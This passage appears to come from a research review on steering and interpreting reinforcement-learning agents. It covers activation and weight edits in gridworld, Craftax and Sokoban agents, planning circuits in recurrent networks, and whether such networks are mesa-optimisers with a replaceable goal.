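Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, tried to add a preference that training had not supplied. Their agent starts at the left of a small grid and must go above or below an obstacle to reach a goal at the right. The shortest path takes four moves either way, and training rewarded the agent only for navigating to the goal. Without steering, it took the top route in 43% of episodes and the bottom in 57%.

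The researchers first tried three existing methods of activation steering. All three start by comparing activations from episodes that used the wanted route with activations from episodes that used the other:

- Contrastive activation addition, or CAA, adds the average difference between the two sets, much as Mini and colleagues built their cheese vector.
- COAST keeps patterns of activation that are typical of the wanted route and suppresses those typical of the other.
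- K-Steer trains a classifier to tell the routes apart and changes the activations to make it report the wanted one.

None of them worked. The team's own method, policy gradient steering or PGS, did, and so did fine-tuning, which changes the network's weights:

| Method | Takes the top route when steered to the top | Takes the bottom route when steered to the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 43% | 57% |
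| Random vector | 45% | 57% |
| CAA | 41% | 52% |
| COAST | 49% | 51% |
| K-Steer | 45% | 56% |
| PGS | 82% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning | 86% | 92% |

The comparison methods fail because the agent chooses its route on the starting square, where it sees the same thing whether it is about to go up or down. A feedforward network therefore has the same activations h in both cases, and their difference is h − h = 0. The activations differ only once the agent is on one route or the other, so the comparison captures the results of the choice rather than its cause. The cheese vector does not have this problem because it comes from two different pictures.

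PGS instead asks how a change in the activations would alter the probability of each move. It scores complete episodes by a new rule, +1 for the top route and −1 for the bottom, and computes

v = average of (G_t − b) ∇_h log π(a_t | o_t),

where G_t is the return under the new rule and b is the average return. This closely resembles the update that trains a policy, except that the gradient is with respect to the activations h and leaves the weights alone. The researchers then add a multiple of v to the activations at every step. The vector has 32 numbers, compared with the 484 weights that fine-tuning adjusts, and removing it restores the original agent.

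PGS had the advantage of editing two layers while the other steering methods edited one, but this does not explain the difference. When the researchers restricted PGS to the same layer as the others, it still produced the top route in 81% of episodes. With only one example of each route, it produced the top route in 82% of episodes and the bottom route in 83%. The average path grew only slightly, from 4.36 moves to about 4.5.

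The vector changes the agent's preference between routes, but it seems to do so crudely, by making "up" more likely even on squares where going up doesn't help. When the vector was fitted to one example of each route, the chance of going up from the start rose from 42% to 73%. On the top right square, where the agent has to go down to reach the goal, the chance of going down fell from 93% to 75%, and the chance of trying to go up rose from 5% to 19%. Making one direction more likely is enough here because the first move decides the route. Poupart and colleagues caution that an effect on behaviour does not establish what the vector represents.

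The goal stays the same throughout, but PGS constructs its vector from a new reward, so it can create a route preference that the network did not represent before. Success therefore does not show that the network already had such a preference to adjust.

The results were less dependable in a football simulator, where the researchers used PGS to make teams pass more. One team went from 6 completed passes per match to about 30. Another team already completed about 70, and a vector fitted to its own matches lowered that number to 28.

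Changing an agent's weights sometimes works where editing its activations fails. *Searching for Goals* describes an agent for Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. Probes on the agent's activations predicted its likely goals no better than the raw observations did, and steering with the probes' vectors did not make it pursue anything else. The researchers then trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one given only for killing cows, and transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of its 5 million weights made it perform about as well on the new task as the retrained copy. This method still requires retraining to produce the transplanted weights. The researchers suspect that the transplants strengthen reflexes the agent already had, and they found no common set of weights that could direct it towards any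 chosen goal.

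## Plans in Sokoban agents

In the mazes described so far, a wrong turn delays an agent by only a few steps. In Sokoban some mistakes are permanent, so an agent benefits from planning its moves in advance. Two groups of researchers have found what look like plans inside Sokoban agents and have edited them.

### Why a wrong push can be fatal

A Sokoban board has 8 × 8 squares inside an outer wall, with four boxes and four target squares. The player pushes a box by walking into it, but cannot pull a box or push two at once. A box in a corner therefore can't be moved again. If that corner is not a target, the level can no longer be solved, no matter how many of its roughly 120 steps the agent has left.

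Other traps are harder to see. Suppose one target lies at the mouth of a corridor with a box beside it, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target earns a point immediately, but it blocks the corridor and makes the level impossible to solve. The agent has to push the near box out of the way first, even though the far box and target may be a dozen squares away.

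Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, generated the levels that later studies use. Their "unfiltered" levels come straight from a random generator. The "medium" set contains only levels that a small trained network had failed ten times, and the "hard" set contains only levels that a larger network had failed ten times.

### A network that computes several times per move

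Guez and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent could learn to plan without a simulator of the game or a built-in search procedure. They used a network called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). An LSTM is a recurrent layer that learns what to keep and what to overwrite in its memory. A ConvLSTM arranges this memory as a grid, so that each square of the board has its own set of numbers.

The DRC stacks several of these layers and runs the whole stack several times on the same image before it makes a move. Each run is a "tick". With three ticks, the memory s after move t is

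s_t = f(f(f(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t), i_t),

where i_t is the processed image and f is one pass through the stack. The last layer's output feeds into the first layer at the next tick, so a network with three layers and three ticks performs nine layers of computation in sequence for every move. Its filters combine information only from neighbouring squares. To carry information across the board faster, the network also computes the average and maximum of each channel and feeds them back to every square.

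After a billion training steps, this network solved 99% of unfiltered levels not used in training. A large feedforward network solved 96%, and an agent with a built-in procedure for simulating future moves solved 84%.

Guez and colleagues made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The agents saw nothing new during this time, but they solved about 5% more of the medium levels. A recurrent network without the grid-shaped memory did not improve. Extra time would help an agent that was planning, but also a network that needed more processing to interpret the picture. Researchers have to look at the activations to decide between these explanations.

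### A map of future moves

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own DRC with three layers and three ticks, which solved 97.3% of new unfiltered levels. They looked for two facts about each square of the board:

- the direction from which the agent will next enter the square
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square

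Either fact can also take the value "never". For example, if a box is going to move two squares right and then one square up onto a target, the correct labels for pushes are "right" on the box's current square, "right" on the next, "up" on the one after that, and "never" on the target. Together, the labels trace the box's route. Researchers can fill in the correct labels only after the episode, because the labels depend on what the agent does later. A probe that reads them at the start is therefore predicting the agent's behaviour.

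Bush and colleagues used probes with only 160 weights each, and each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. For each of the four directions, the probes had F1 scores between 72 and 84 out of 100 for the agent's movements and between 80 and 93 for the boxes' movements, depending on the layer.

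As a baseline, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the raw observation instead of the activations. Given a single square, this probe scored zero for most directions, but it is a weak baseline because one square shows only what is on it. In a fairer comparison, where both kinds of probe received a 3 × 3 patch, the baseline scored 33 to 35 for the agent's movements and 40 to 42 for the boxes', while the probes on activations scored 85 to 87 and 92 to 94. The network has therefore computed a good deal that a linear probe cannot get from the nearby squares.

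The plan seems to be organised by place rather than by time. Bush and colleagues also trained probes on a whole layer to predict the agent's move one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights but did only slightly better than their baseline. A map of arrows shows where everything will go but doesn't fully specify the order. If the agent's planned paths cross, for instance, the map alone may not show which it will take first.

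### How the map fills in

Bush and colleagues applied the probes after every tick and watched the arrows appear. Some chains of arrows grew forwards from a box, others grew backwards from a target, and several could grow at once. Searching from both ends is often efficient because each half of the route can be short.

The agent also seemed to revise bad plans. In one level, the arrows initially took a box down a short corridor, where the box would have blocked the agent from reaching the square it needed to push from. Over the next few ticks, the arrows switched to a longer route that worked. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route mid-episode, the agent planned another route. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the agent used it in some levels but not in others.

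Bush and colleagues chose these examples from levels they had designed to make plans easy to see, so the examples do not show how often each pattern occurs. They got firmer evidence by varying the corridor's length from 2 to 14 squares in levels with the trap described above, where the agent must not seal the corridor. The agent needed no extra time steps to solve at least half the levels with the shortest corridors, but needed three to solve as many with the longest. We would expect this if a chain of arrows grows backwards from the far end and has to reach the mouth of the corridor before the agent makes its first push.

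The two groups disagree about whether this process is a search. Bush and colleagues think the agent evaluates possible plans and chooses among them. Taufeeque and colleagues also saw plans change, but they found no sign that the network holds several complete plans at once and compares their values. They suggest, with low confidence, that it does not. A network could instead improve a single plan bit by bit, using learned rules about which arrows fit together.

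### Making the agent take the longer route

To test whether the arrows control behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same solution. In one type, the agent could take either of two paths to the part of the board with the boxes, and in the other, it could push a box to a target along either of two paths. They made 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. Without an edit, the agent took the short route.

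The edit had two parts. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations at squares along the short route, and repeated this at every step. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the agent had set off along it. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the longer way. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar size:

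| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors worked much better than the random ones, but the random vectors still did surprisingly well in most columns. The random vectors' results also varied widely, with standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points for the agent's route. Some disturbances along the short route were apparently enough to make the agent avoid it.

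Leaving out the "never" part made the edits less successful, more so for the agent's own path than for the box's route. Much of the effect on the agent's path therefore came from closing the short route, similar to the effect of zeroing three arms of the cross for the Heist agent.

Bush and colleagues also used edits to help the agent. They made 200 levels with the corridor trap, none of which the agent could solve without extra time. In one version of the edit, they added a single arrow at the mouth of the corridor, as if the agent already planned to walk in. When they made this edit in the second layer, the agent often solved the level. To do so, it had to push the near box aside, although the edit contained no information about that box. The rest of the network must have computed what the planned step implied for the box, which is good evidence that the arrows are part of a planning process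 and do not just trigger individual moves.

Adding an arrow that pointed the near box out of the way worked well in the third layer, but in the second it did no better than adding a random vector. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between plans in the second layer or just after it, and still updates the boxes' routes in the third.

### A harder test on standard levels

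The handmade levels give the agent a clear choice between two workable routes. Taufeeque and colleagues tested their own DRC on standard hard levels, where they tried to change the direction of a move at many points in the game. Their box probe predicts the same thing as Bush and colleagues' box probe, but their agent probe predicts how the agent will leave a square rather than how it will enter it.

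They also edited the activations differently. Bush and colleagues added the vector w for the wanted direction to the activations h,

h′ = h + w,

whatever the network already represented. This raises the probe's score for that direction by a fixed amount, ‖w‖². Suppose the score for "up" is 4, the score for "down" is 20, and ‖w‖² is 5. If the two vectors are at right angles, "up" rises to 9 and "down" remains at 20, so the probe still reads "down".

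Taufeeque and colleagues instead used the formula given earlier for the smallest possible change to raise the wanted score to a chosen threshold, and set the scores for the other directions and for "never" to zero. With their threshold of 30 for boxes, the score for "up" would go from 4 to 30 and the score for "down" from 20 to 0. They report that they needed this method to see any effect on standard hard levels.

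With this method, editing a box's direction changed its movement as intended in 49.3% of cases, compared with 7.1% for the agent's direction. The researchers noticed that edits to boxes tended to fail when the push would cause a simple deadlock, such as leaving a box against a wall that it would later have to move away from. They therefore calculated a "best-case" success rate, which counts a case as a success if any of the three alternative directions works without causing such a deadlock. This rate was 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent.

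Allowing three attempts inflates the best-case figures. If the attempts were independent, a 49.3% chance of success on each would produce at least one success 87% of the time, and a 7.1% chance would do so 20% of the time. The best-case figures are therefore no evidence that deadlocks explain most of the failures. The average figure for boxes is still strong, since the edits changed only one square and many of the moves they were meant to produce would have been bad ones.

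The figures for the agent's path are much further apart, at more than 90% in the handmade levels and 7.1% in the standard ones. The studies differ in several ways that could contribute:

- Bush and colleagues edited many squares along the short route, while Taufeeque and colleagues edited one.
- Both paths in the handmade levels led to the same boxes, so a change of path did not interfere with the plan for the boxes.
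- The networks had different amounts of training, and the probes for the agent predicted different things.

The second difference probably matters. In levels that Taufeeque and colleagues built, editing the agent's direction worked when two paths were equally good. They conclude that the agent mainly follows its plan for the boxes and relies less on the arrows for its own movement. If so, an edit that sends the agent away from the box it needs to push next will usually fail, because the plan for the boxes has not changed.

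### Pacing to gain time

The plan takes time to form, and the agent sometimes gains that time by walking in a loop, which Taufeeque and colleagues call pacing. On medium levels, they found 13,702 loops in which the agent returned to where the loop began without touching a box. The agent loses 0.4 points in a four-step loop, which is little compared with the 10 points for finishing if the loop prevents a mistake that would forfeit them.

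Most loops began in the first five steps of a level, when the plan was least complete. If pacing gives the network time to compute, standing still should work just as well. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. The researchers also stopped the agent just before it began a loop and made it wait for as many steps as the loop had taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then made the same moves that had originally followed the loop for at least 30 steps, so the walking itself evidently made little difference in these levels.

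Probes also showed that the plan was worse when a loop began. On hard levels, the box probe scored 51 at the start of loops and 68 at the same stage of other episodes. Its score then rose by 0.96 points per step during loops, compared with 0.60 elsewhere. This faster rise is weaker evidence than the waiting experiments, because a poor plan has more room to improve.

The researchers then trained new agents that could choose to wait, with a smaller penalty for waiting than for moving. As the penalty for waiting shrank, the agents waited more, while the total number of steps spent waiting or walking in loops stayed about the same. Training therefore seems to favour delay when the plan is incomplete. The network need not represent a reason for the delay, or even that it is delaying. A probe for whether the agent was in a loop scored only 31, compared with 13 for always guessing that it was.

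Extra time helps the agent mainly by preventing hasty pushes. In levels that it could solve only with six extra steps, the agent put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it did not get them. An experimenter is therefore editing a plan that the network keeps revising, which may explain why some edits have to be repeated to last.

### Reproducing the findings

The two studies trained separate networks, and researchers in both could predict and change the movements of boxes. The studies are not fully independent, since they share an author and Taufeeque and colleagues adapted some of their probes from the other study.

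Taufeeque and colleagues found similar plans in two other networks. A smaller DRC, with one layer and one tick, also improved its plan over time and paced, but it was worse at predicting distant moves. A feedforward network had a box plan that a probe could read with a score of 84.5, close to the 86.4 for the main DRC. This network had no memory, so it computed the plan afresh at each step and did not improve it over time. A network can therefore represent a plan without recurrence, but it needs recurrence to refine the plan over several moves.

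Du and Chung's *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026) tested whether AI systems could rediscover Bush and colleagues' results. Du and Chung used Station, an environment in which six language-model agents run experiments, write papers and read one another's work. They gave the agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it forms internal plans, but withheld the original paper and web access. They had divided that paper's findings into eleven parts, and the agents recovered an average of 8.33 (75.8%) over three runs.

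The agents were best at finding activations that predict future moves, and weaker at explaining how plans form and at using edits to control those plans. They did not find that plans grow from both boxes and targets, but this is not evidence against the claim, since they may never have looked for it. They did less well on edits partly because the scoring required particular methods, including the use of levels with a short and a long route.

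Station's result makes it less likely that the basic finding depends on one team's analysis choices. It is weaker evidence on whether other Sokoban agents learn to plan, because the AI agents examined a network that Du and Chung had supplied. The replication is also not fully independent, because Chung co-wrote both papers and the language models, which date from 2026, could have been trained on the original findings.

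### Another route to the same solution

In the levels with two routes, Bush and colleagues counted an edit as successful only if the agent finished the puzzle, so an agent that pursued a different goal instead would have counted as a failure. Their experiments therefore show that an edit can change how the agent reaches its usual goal, but they could not have shown that an edit gave it a new one. In the levels with the corridor trap, the edits made the agent better at the task it had learned from its fixed reward.

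In Taufeeque and colleagues' tests, which did not require the agent to finish, the agent often departed from the imposed plan. In one nearly empty level, they used edits to dictate a box's directions for four steps, and the agent followed them. When they stopped on the fifth step, the agent took a simpler route to the target instead of continuing along the one they had laid out. They report that this usually happens when they stop imposing a poor plan, but they give no figure.

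The effect of an edit can last longer when the imposed plan is as good as the alternatives. In a level with two equally good paths, the unedited agent went right for three steps, turned back and went left. When the researchers made an edit on the first step only, the agent kept to the path they had chosen. The network seems to replace a plan when it can find a better one, and the edits do not seem to change what makes a plan better.

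Part of this resistance may come from the contradictory activations that remained at other squares. Taufeeque and colleagues think these could explain both the abandoned plans and the refusal to create deadlocks. This explanation is less convincing for the nearly empty level, where the box had already moved and the agent found a good route from its new position.

The edits therefore redirect the agent's plan without changing its objective. To make the agent move the boxes to unmarked squares, an experimenter using these methods would probably have to work out the pushes for each new level and keep imposing them, because the network would still plan routes to the targets.

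## Whether the Sokoban network represents its objective

When researchers stop editing its plan, the Sokoban network goes back to planning ways to get boxes onto targets, so something in the network must keep producing such plans. If it is a separate representation of "boxes on targets", an experimenter might be able to replace it and get an agent that puts boxes somewhere else. Otherwise, the objective may exist only in how the network computes its plans.

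*Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines how the weights of one trained network turn a picture of the board into a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues had already studied the same network with probes.

### Directions stored in channels

The network's 192 stored numbers for each square form two sets of 96. The researchers concentrated on one set because the other looked similar and mattered less to performance. They inspected its 96 channels and labelled them by hand:

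| Type of channel | Number | What it mainly marks |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | squares from which the agent will push a box in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | squares that the agent will leave in one direction |
| Combined path | 29 | paths in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | the agent's next move |
| Entity | 8 | targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | unclear |

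The first three types, 59 channels in all, are the *path channels*. If a "down" channel for boxes is strongly active on a square, the agent will push a box down from there. The probes described earlier combined information from these channels.

The network has separate channels for roughly the next 10 steps and for 10 to 50 steps ahead. This lets it record that one box will leave a square to the right and that another will later leave the same square downwards, which a single set of arrows could not do. The later move stays in a long-term "down" channel until the first box has gone, then passes to a short-term one.

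### How the network draws a path

The first filters detect boxes and targets in the image and start a path at each. Suppose a box is on square 2 of an open row and a target is on square 8. The "right" channels become active on squares 2 and 3, beside the box, and on squares 6 and 7, from which a box pushed right would reach the target.

Other filters, which the researchers call plan extension kernels, lengthen these pieces. Some copy an activation to the next square in the same direction, and others copy it to the previous square. In the example, they fill in squares 4 and 5, joining the two pieces. Another group passes activation from one direction's channels to another's, so that a path can turn. These turning filters have smaller weights, so paths tend to run straight until something stops them.

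Taufeeque and colleagues describe the kernels as a transition model, a representation of what each action does. The kernel for "right", for example, reflects that pushing a box right moves it one square right.

Other filters add negative values that stop a path from growing where it reaches a target, a wall or a square next to a box. The plan extension kernels can also carry negative values back along a path, which erases it. In one 20 × 20 level, a path growing backwards from the target reached a junction where it could go straight or turn. It went straight, turned at a wall and ran into a second wall. Negative values then spread back to the junction, the other branch became active, and that branch met the path from the box. When the researchers made the negative values at the second wall positive, the network drew its path through the wall.

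The researchers tried the same edit in 512 levels, at points where a path was fading next to a negative square. Making that square positive stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term channels. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels, including the competition between directions.

### One box and two equal routes

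The competition is easiest to follow in a purpose-built level with one box and two equally good routes to the target. The agent can push the box down and then right, or right and then down. By the second tick of the first step, parts of both routes are visible, and the "down" and "right" channels are about equally active on the box's square.

Short-term channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, so a small lead grows. As a simplified illustration with invented numbers, let d and r be the activations for "down" and "right", and suppose each update gives

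d′ = 1.5d − 0.5r and r′ = 1.5r − 0.5d.

Then d′ − r′ = 2(d − r), so the gap doubles with each update. If d starts at 0.52 and r at 0.50, they reach 0.83 and 0.19 after five updates. The real network has learned weights and more complicated updates, but it also turns a slight advantage into a clear choice.

In the level with two routes, "down" beats "right" on the box's square by the end of the second step, and the route that starts with "right" disappears. "Down" has the advantage because its channel reinforces itself more strongly than the "right" channel does. Setting the weights between the two channels to zero kept both routes active.

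The agent's channels copy the box's path, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box to push it. They also extend a path from the agent to the box. The next-action channels then pick out the move on the agent's current square and pass it to the final layers.

### Evidence that the path channels hold the plan

To test whether the path channels carry the plan from one step to the next, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those the network computes from the previous image alone, starting with an empty memory. This removed what the network had built up over several steps but kept anything it could work out immediately.

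Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 cut the rate by 10.5%. The difference is not just due to the number of channels, because the same treatment of 37 randomly chosen path channels cut the rate by 41.3%. The plan therefore seems to be mainly in the path channels, although the others store something useful too.

The researchers also edited channels according to their labels, to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take. They tested this on 10,000 moves:

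| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Next-action channels, across the board | 99.7% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Earlier box probe | 82.5% |
| Earlier agent probe | 20.7% |

The results for the next-action channels are unsurprising, because these channels feed almost directly into the agent's choice of move. The 88.1% for the box channels is more informative, but it counts an edit as a success if any alternative action worked, so it should be compared with the box probe's best-case figure of 82.5%, not its average of 49.3%. For boxes, then, the channels are only slightly better than the probe. The improvement is much larger for the agent's movements, and the researchers think the 53.2% figure would have been higher if they had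 excluded moments when the agent was pushing a box, because the channels for the agent's movements matter little then.

The researchers trained four more networks from different random starting points. These also had short- and long-term path channels and similar plan extension kernels, and most had the same pattern of competition between directions. The mechanism is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. However, the researchers compared the networks' structure and do not report repeating the edits on the additional networks. All five networks also have the same architecture, which may favour this way of planning.

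### The mesa-optimiser claim

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective function it represents explicitly. A *mesa-optimiser* is an optimiser produced by training, and its *mesa-objective* is the criterion it uses to choose, which may differ from the reward.

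We cannot tell from behaviour alone whether something is an optimiser in this sense. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer, not the cap, searched for a way to do that.

FAR.AI, the organisation behind the Sokoban research, called the network a mesa-optimiser before working out its mechanism. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024) presents the work as a first step towards detecting mesa-optimisers, understanding their goals, and modifying those goals or how the systems plan. The main evidence at the time was that extra time helped the agent, but a commenter on the online post pointed out that the network might only be using this time to process the picture further.

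In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque and colleagues say that the network is a mesa-optimiser, citing its planning process and what they call its learned value function. They treat the path activations themselves as the value function, because stronger paths suppress weaker ones and negative values erase paths that lead nowhere. Elsewhere they are more cautious about the value function. Their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, still call the network a mesa-optimiser but say it has only "sort of a value function". The abstract of the conference paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026), calls the algorithm "planning-like" and mentions neither a value function nor mesa-optimisers.

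### Does the network search?

In their earlier study, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the network does not search, meaning that it does not generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the one with the highest value. Part of their evidence was that the number of extra steps the network needed to solve a level had little relation to the number of positions a standard search program had to examine.

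The later work weakens this conclusion. In the level with two routes, the network represents parts of both at once and then eliminates one. In the level with the dead end, it abandons one branch for another. This is much closer to search than repeatedly improving a single plan would be.

It is less clear that the network evaluates predicted outcomes. The earlier study included value probes, which were trained to predict the critic's estimate of future reward. Probes given a whole layer explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in the critic's output, depending on the layer. Probes given one square at a time explained 41.0% to 79.2%, and the researchers could not see any pattern in these probes' output that corresponded to the values of different plans.

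A probe given only each channel's average did almost as well as the one given the whole layer. The researchers suspect that both probes were indirectly counting the squares on the agent's planned path, a count that almost determines the remaining reward. If so, the critic's estimate is a by-product of the plan and does not help to choose it.

These probes were trained to predict future reward, so they could have missed a value represented in another form. The later paper proposes one such form, in which the strength of a path serves as its value.

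### The first route to connect wins

The training reward subtracts 0.1 points per step, so a network that computed a route's value from its reward would favor shorter routes. The agent usually does take the shortest route, but Taufeeque and colleagues suspected this was because paths grow one square at a time, so a short path normally joins the box to the target before a long one does.

A test to separate the two explanations used a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. It started the network with both paths partly drawn in its memory, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one, because that path reached the target with a higher activation. Taking the longer route would have scored at least 0.6 points lower than taking the shorter one. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network chose the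 shorter one.

The result comes from a single handmade level with an artificial starting state, but it fits the mechanism well. "Take the shortest route" and "take the first route to connect" usually give the same route in training, much as going to the cheese and going to the corner usually coincided in the maze's training levels. The path activations do not seem to encode the penalty for each step at all.

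This does not by itself refute the mesa-optimiser claim, since a mesa-objective can differ from the reward. A criterion such as "connect this box to a target without hitting anything" could be such an objective. But the network does not appear to store this criterion as a function that it applies to finished plans. Instead, many separate weights make paths start at targets, stop at targets and fade at walls, and their combined effect is to leave good plans.

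*Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* argues that the requirement of an explicit objective is too strict. The requirement would exclude humans, the usual example of mesa-optimisers, because most human optimisation is implicit. There is a good case that the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimiser under a looser definition, but a network can meet that definition without containing a separate objective that someone could replace.

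The plan and its evaluation are also hard to edit separately in this network, because the same activations serve as both. Strengthening the activation for "down" on a square makes the downward route more competitive but also adds "down" to the plan. To make the agent prefer a certain kind of route in every level, an experimenter would have to change the weights that determine how such routes gain strength.

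### Probing for the next target

A network might represent which target it means to fill next even if it has no explicit objective. In the earlier study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained one probe to identify the next target and another to identify the next box that the agent would move. They then edited the activations to change each probe's prediction:

| Probe | Prediction score (F1) | Edits that worked, on average | Edits that worked, best case |
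|---|---|---|---|
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |

The edits for the next target almost always failed. Since the probe also predicted poorly, it may not have found the right activations. The edits also changed only one square, which left the existing paths to other targets in place. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the network has no representation of the next target, but it does not support the idea that an experimenter can redirect the agent by changing a single "next target" variable.

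The network may not need such a variable, because it draws paths for each box separately and the agent can follow whichever path it takes up first. The researchers do not know what determines when the agent switches from one box to another. Sometimes moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, changes which plan the agent follows for no apparent reason.

Handling boxes separately could also explain a failure in the earlier study, where the agent kept trying to put two boxes on the same target. Each path makes sense by itself, but they cannot both succeed. An agent that checked its plans against the objective of putting every box on its own target should have rejected this plan. This is only one example, and a planner with the right objective can still make mistakes, but we would expect this failure if the network does not represent the finished puzzle.

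### Larger boards

Taufeeque and colleagues have made one kind of edit that improves the agent's planning across a class of levels. The network's final layers accept only boards of 10 × 10 squares, including the outer wall, so the team replaced them with a small probe that reads the next move from the last recurrent layer. On standard medium levels, the probe's move matched that of the original layers 77.9% of the time. With the probe, the network solved 64 of 484 existing levels that were larger than 10 × 10 in both directions.

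The network failed on some large levels that look easy. In one family of levels, where it has to push boxes along a zigzag corridor, it solved sizes up to 15 × 15 and failed on every larger one, however much extra time it had. It solved the level with the dead end at 20 × 20 but not at 30 × 30 or 40 × 40.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that path activations faded after about 10 to 15 squares. The network had trained only on small boards, where paths rarely need to be longer. They multiplied the weights that update and maintain the stored activations by 1.2, a technique they call weight steering. The agent could then solve zigzag levels up to 25 × 25 and the dead-end level up to 40 × 40.

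With a factor of 1.4, the plan for the 40 × 40 level got stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere changed chaotically. Multiplying all the network's weights, or only those of the path channels, worked less well than this method.

This edit lasts and needs no information about the particular level. Its success is good evidence that the researchers understand how paths grow. But it makes the agent better at reaching the same end state, so it doesn't show whether anyone could redirect the agent to a different one.

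### Trying to change the end state

The eight entity channels mainly mark targets, and their activations mostly reflect what is visible in the picture. When the researchers predicted each channel's activations from visible objects alone, the correlation was 0.71 for the entity channels and 0.21 for the box-movement channels. Adding future movements raised the correlation only to 0.77 for the entity channels, but to 0.66 for the box-movement channels. The entity channels therefore seem to represent where things are, much like the channels that follow the cheese in the maze agent.

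Some of these channels clearly matter. Removing one changed what happened in 18 of 20 levels, though it also responds to boxes and to the agent's future positions. But neither study reports an edit that makes the entity channels mark a different square as a target, and nobody appears to have tried to make this network seek a different end state.

An experimenter could start by moving a target's activation to an empty square. If the agent then pushed a box there and left it, the edit would have changed its target for that level. This might be harder than moving the cheese, because every layer receives the image at every tick and the first filters start paths directly from the targets in the image. The real target would keep producing a competing path unless the experimenter suppressed that path too.

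*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a simpler network from the start of the same line of research. The network receives a picture of a maze with two marked squares and draws the route between them, apparently by eliminating dead ends. It is easy to redirect by marking different squares. It can connect any two squares, so the post calls it "technically a learned optimizer", but one with a very limited range of goals. The Sokoban network also connects things marked in its picture, and it may be no more flexible about what to connect.

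Changing the objective would require an edit that works in every new level without specifying where the boxes go. Targets are red in the picture, so we could alter the network's first filters to make it start paths at squares of another colour. But those filters are linear, so swapping two colours in their weights has exactly the same effect as swapping the colours in every picture. Even if the agent reliably pushed boxes onto the new squares, we could say either that it had a new objective or that it was mistaking those squares for targets.

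A more convincing test would give the agent an end state not marked by any colour, such as all four boxes in a row. The network would then have to work out where each box should go from the positions of the others. Nothing researchers have found in the network so far does this, because its paths start from individual boxes and from targets already in the picture.

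## Whether one fixed reward should produce a separate goal

The Sokoban network plans routes to its targets, but no one has found "boxes on targets" stored in it as a separate rule. Researchers disagree about whether to expect such a rule. Some argue that training favours a general planner with a goal that engineers could replace. Others argue that a fixed goal will merge with the rest of the network, or that training produces many influences on behaviour rather than a single goal.

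### The argument for general-purpose search

The main argument for a separate goal comes from John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*. Wentworth defines a general-purpose search process as one that takes any goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan for achieving it. A route planner that accepts any start and destination is a simple example. The process does not have to list complete plans and score each one. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store might find a free hour in their calendar, then choose a shop near where they will be then, without comparing whole trips.

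The argument starts from the claim that a system facing many different problems in training cannot store an answer to each, so it has to compute the answers. The maze networks support this for locations. The network trained with cheese in a single square ignored cheese elsewhere, while those trained with cheese placed across larger regions responded to its position. But the goal object was always cheese, so these networks don't show what happens when the object varies too. Wentworth expects general-purpose search only if "the environment varies enough", and gives no measure of how much is enough.

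Many problems also break down into smaller problems of the same kind. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, a route planner can look for routes to San Francisco or Sacramento and continue from there. One process that accepts different endpoints can find all of these routes, and a network can encode it more compactly than a separate process for each route. A network might therefore learn a search that accepts many targets even if the reward specifies only one final goal. Ivan Vendrov, commenting on Wentworth's post, agrees that this favours search, but only in recurrent networks.

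The experiments do show that the networks use the same components for different objects. The Sokoban network extends every box's path with the same filters, and in Heist the same channels respond to the keys and the gem. However, a convolutional layer applies its filters across the whole image whether or not the task rewards sharing. The range of targets is also narrow, with four kinds of object in Heist and marked squares in Sokoban.

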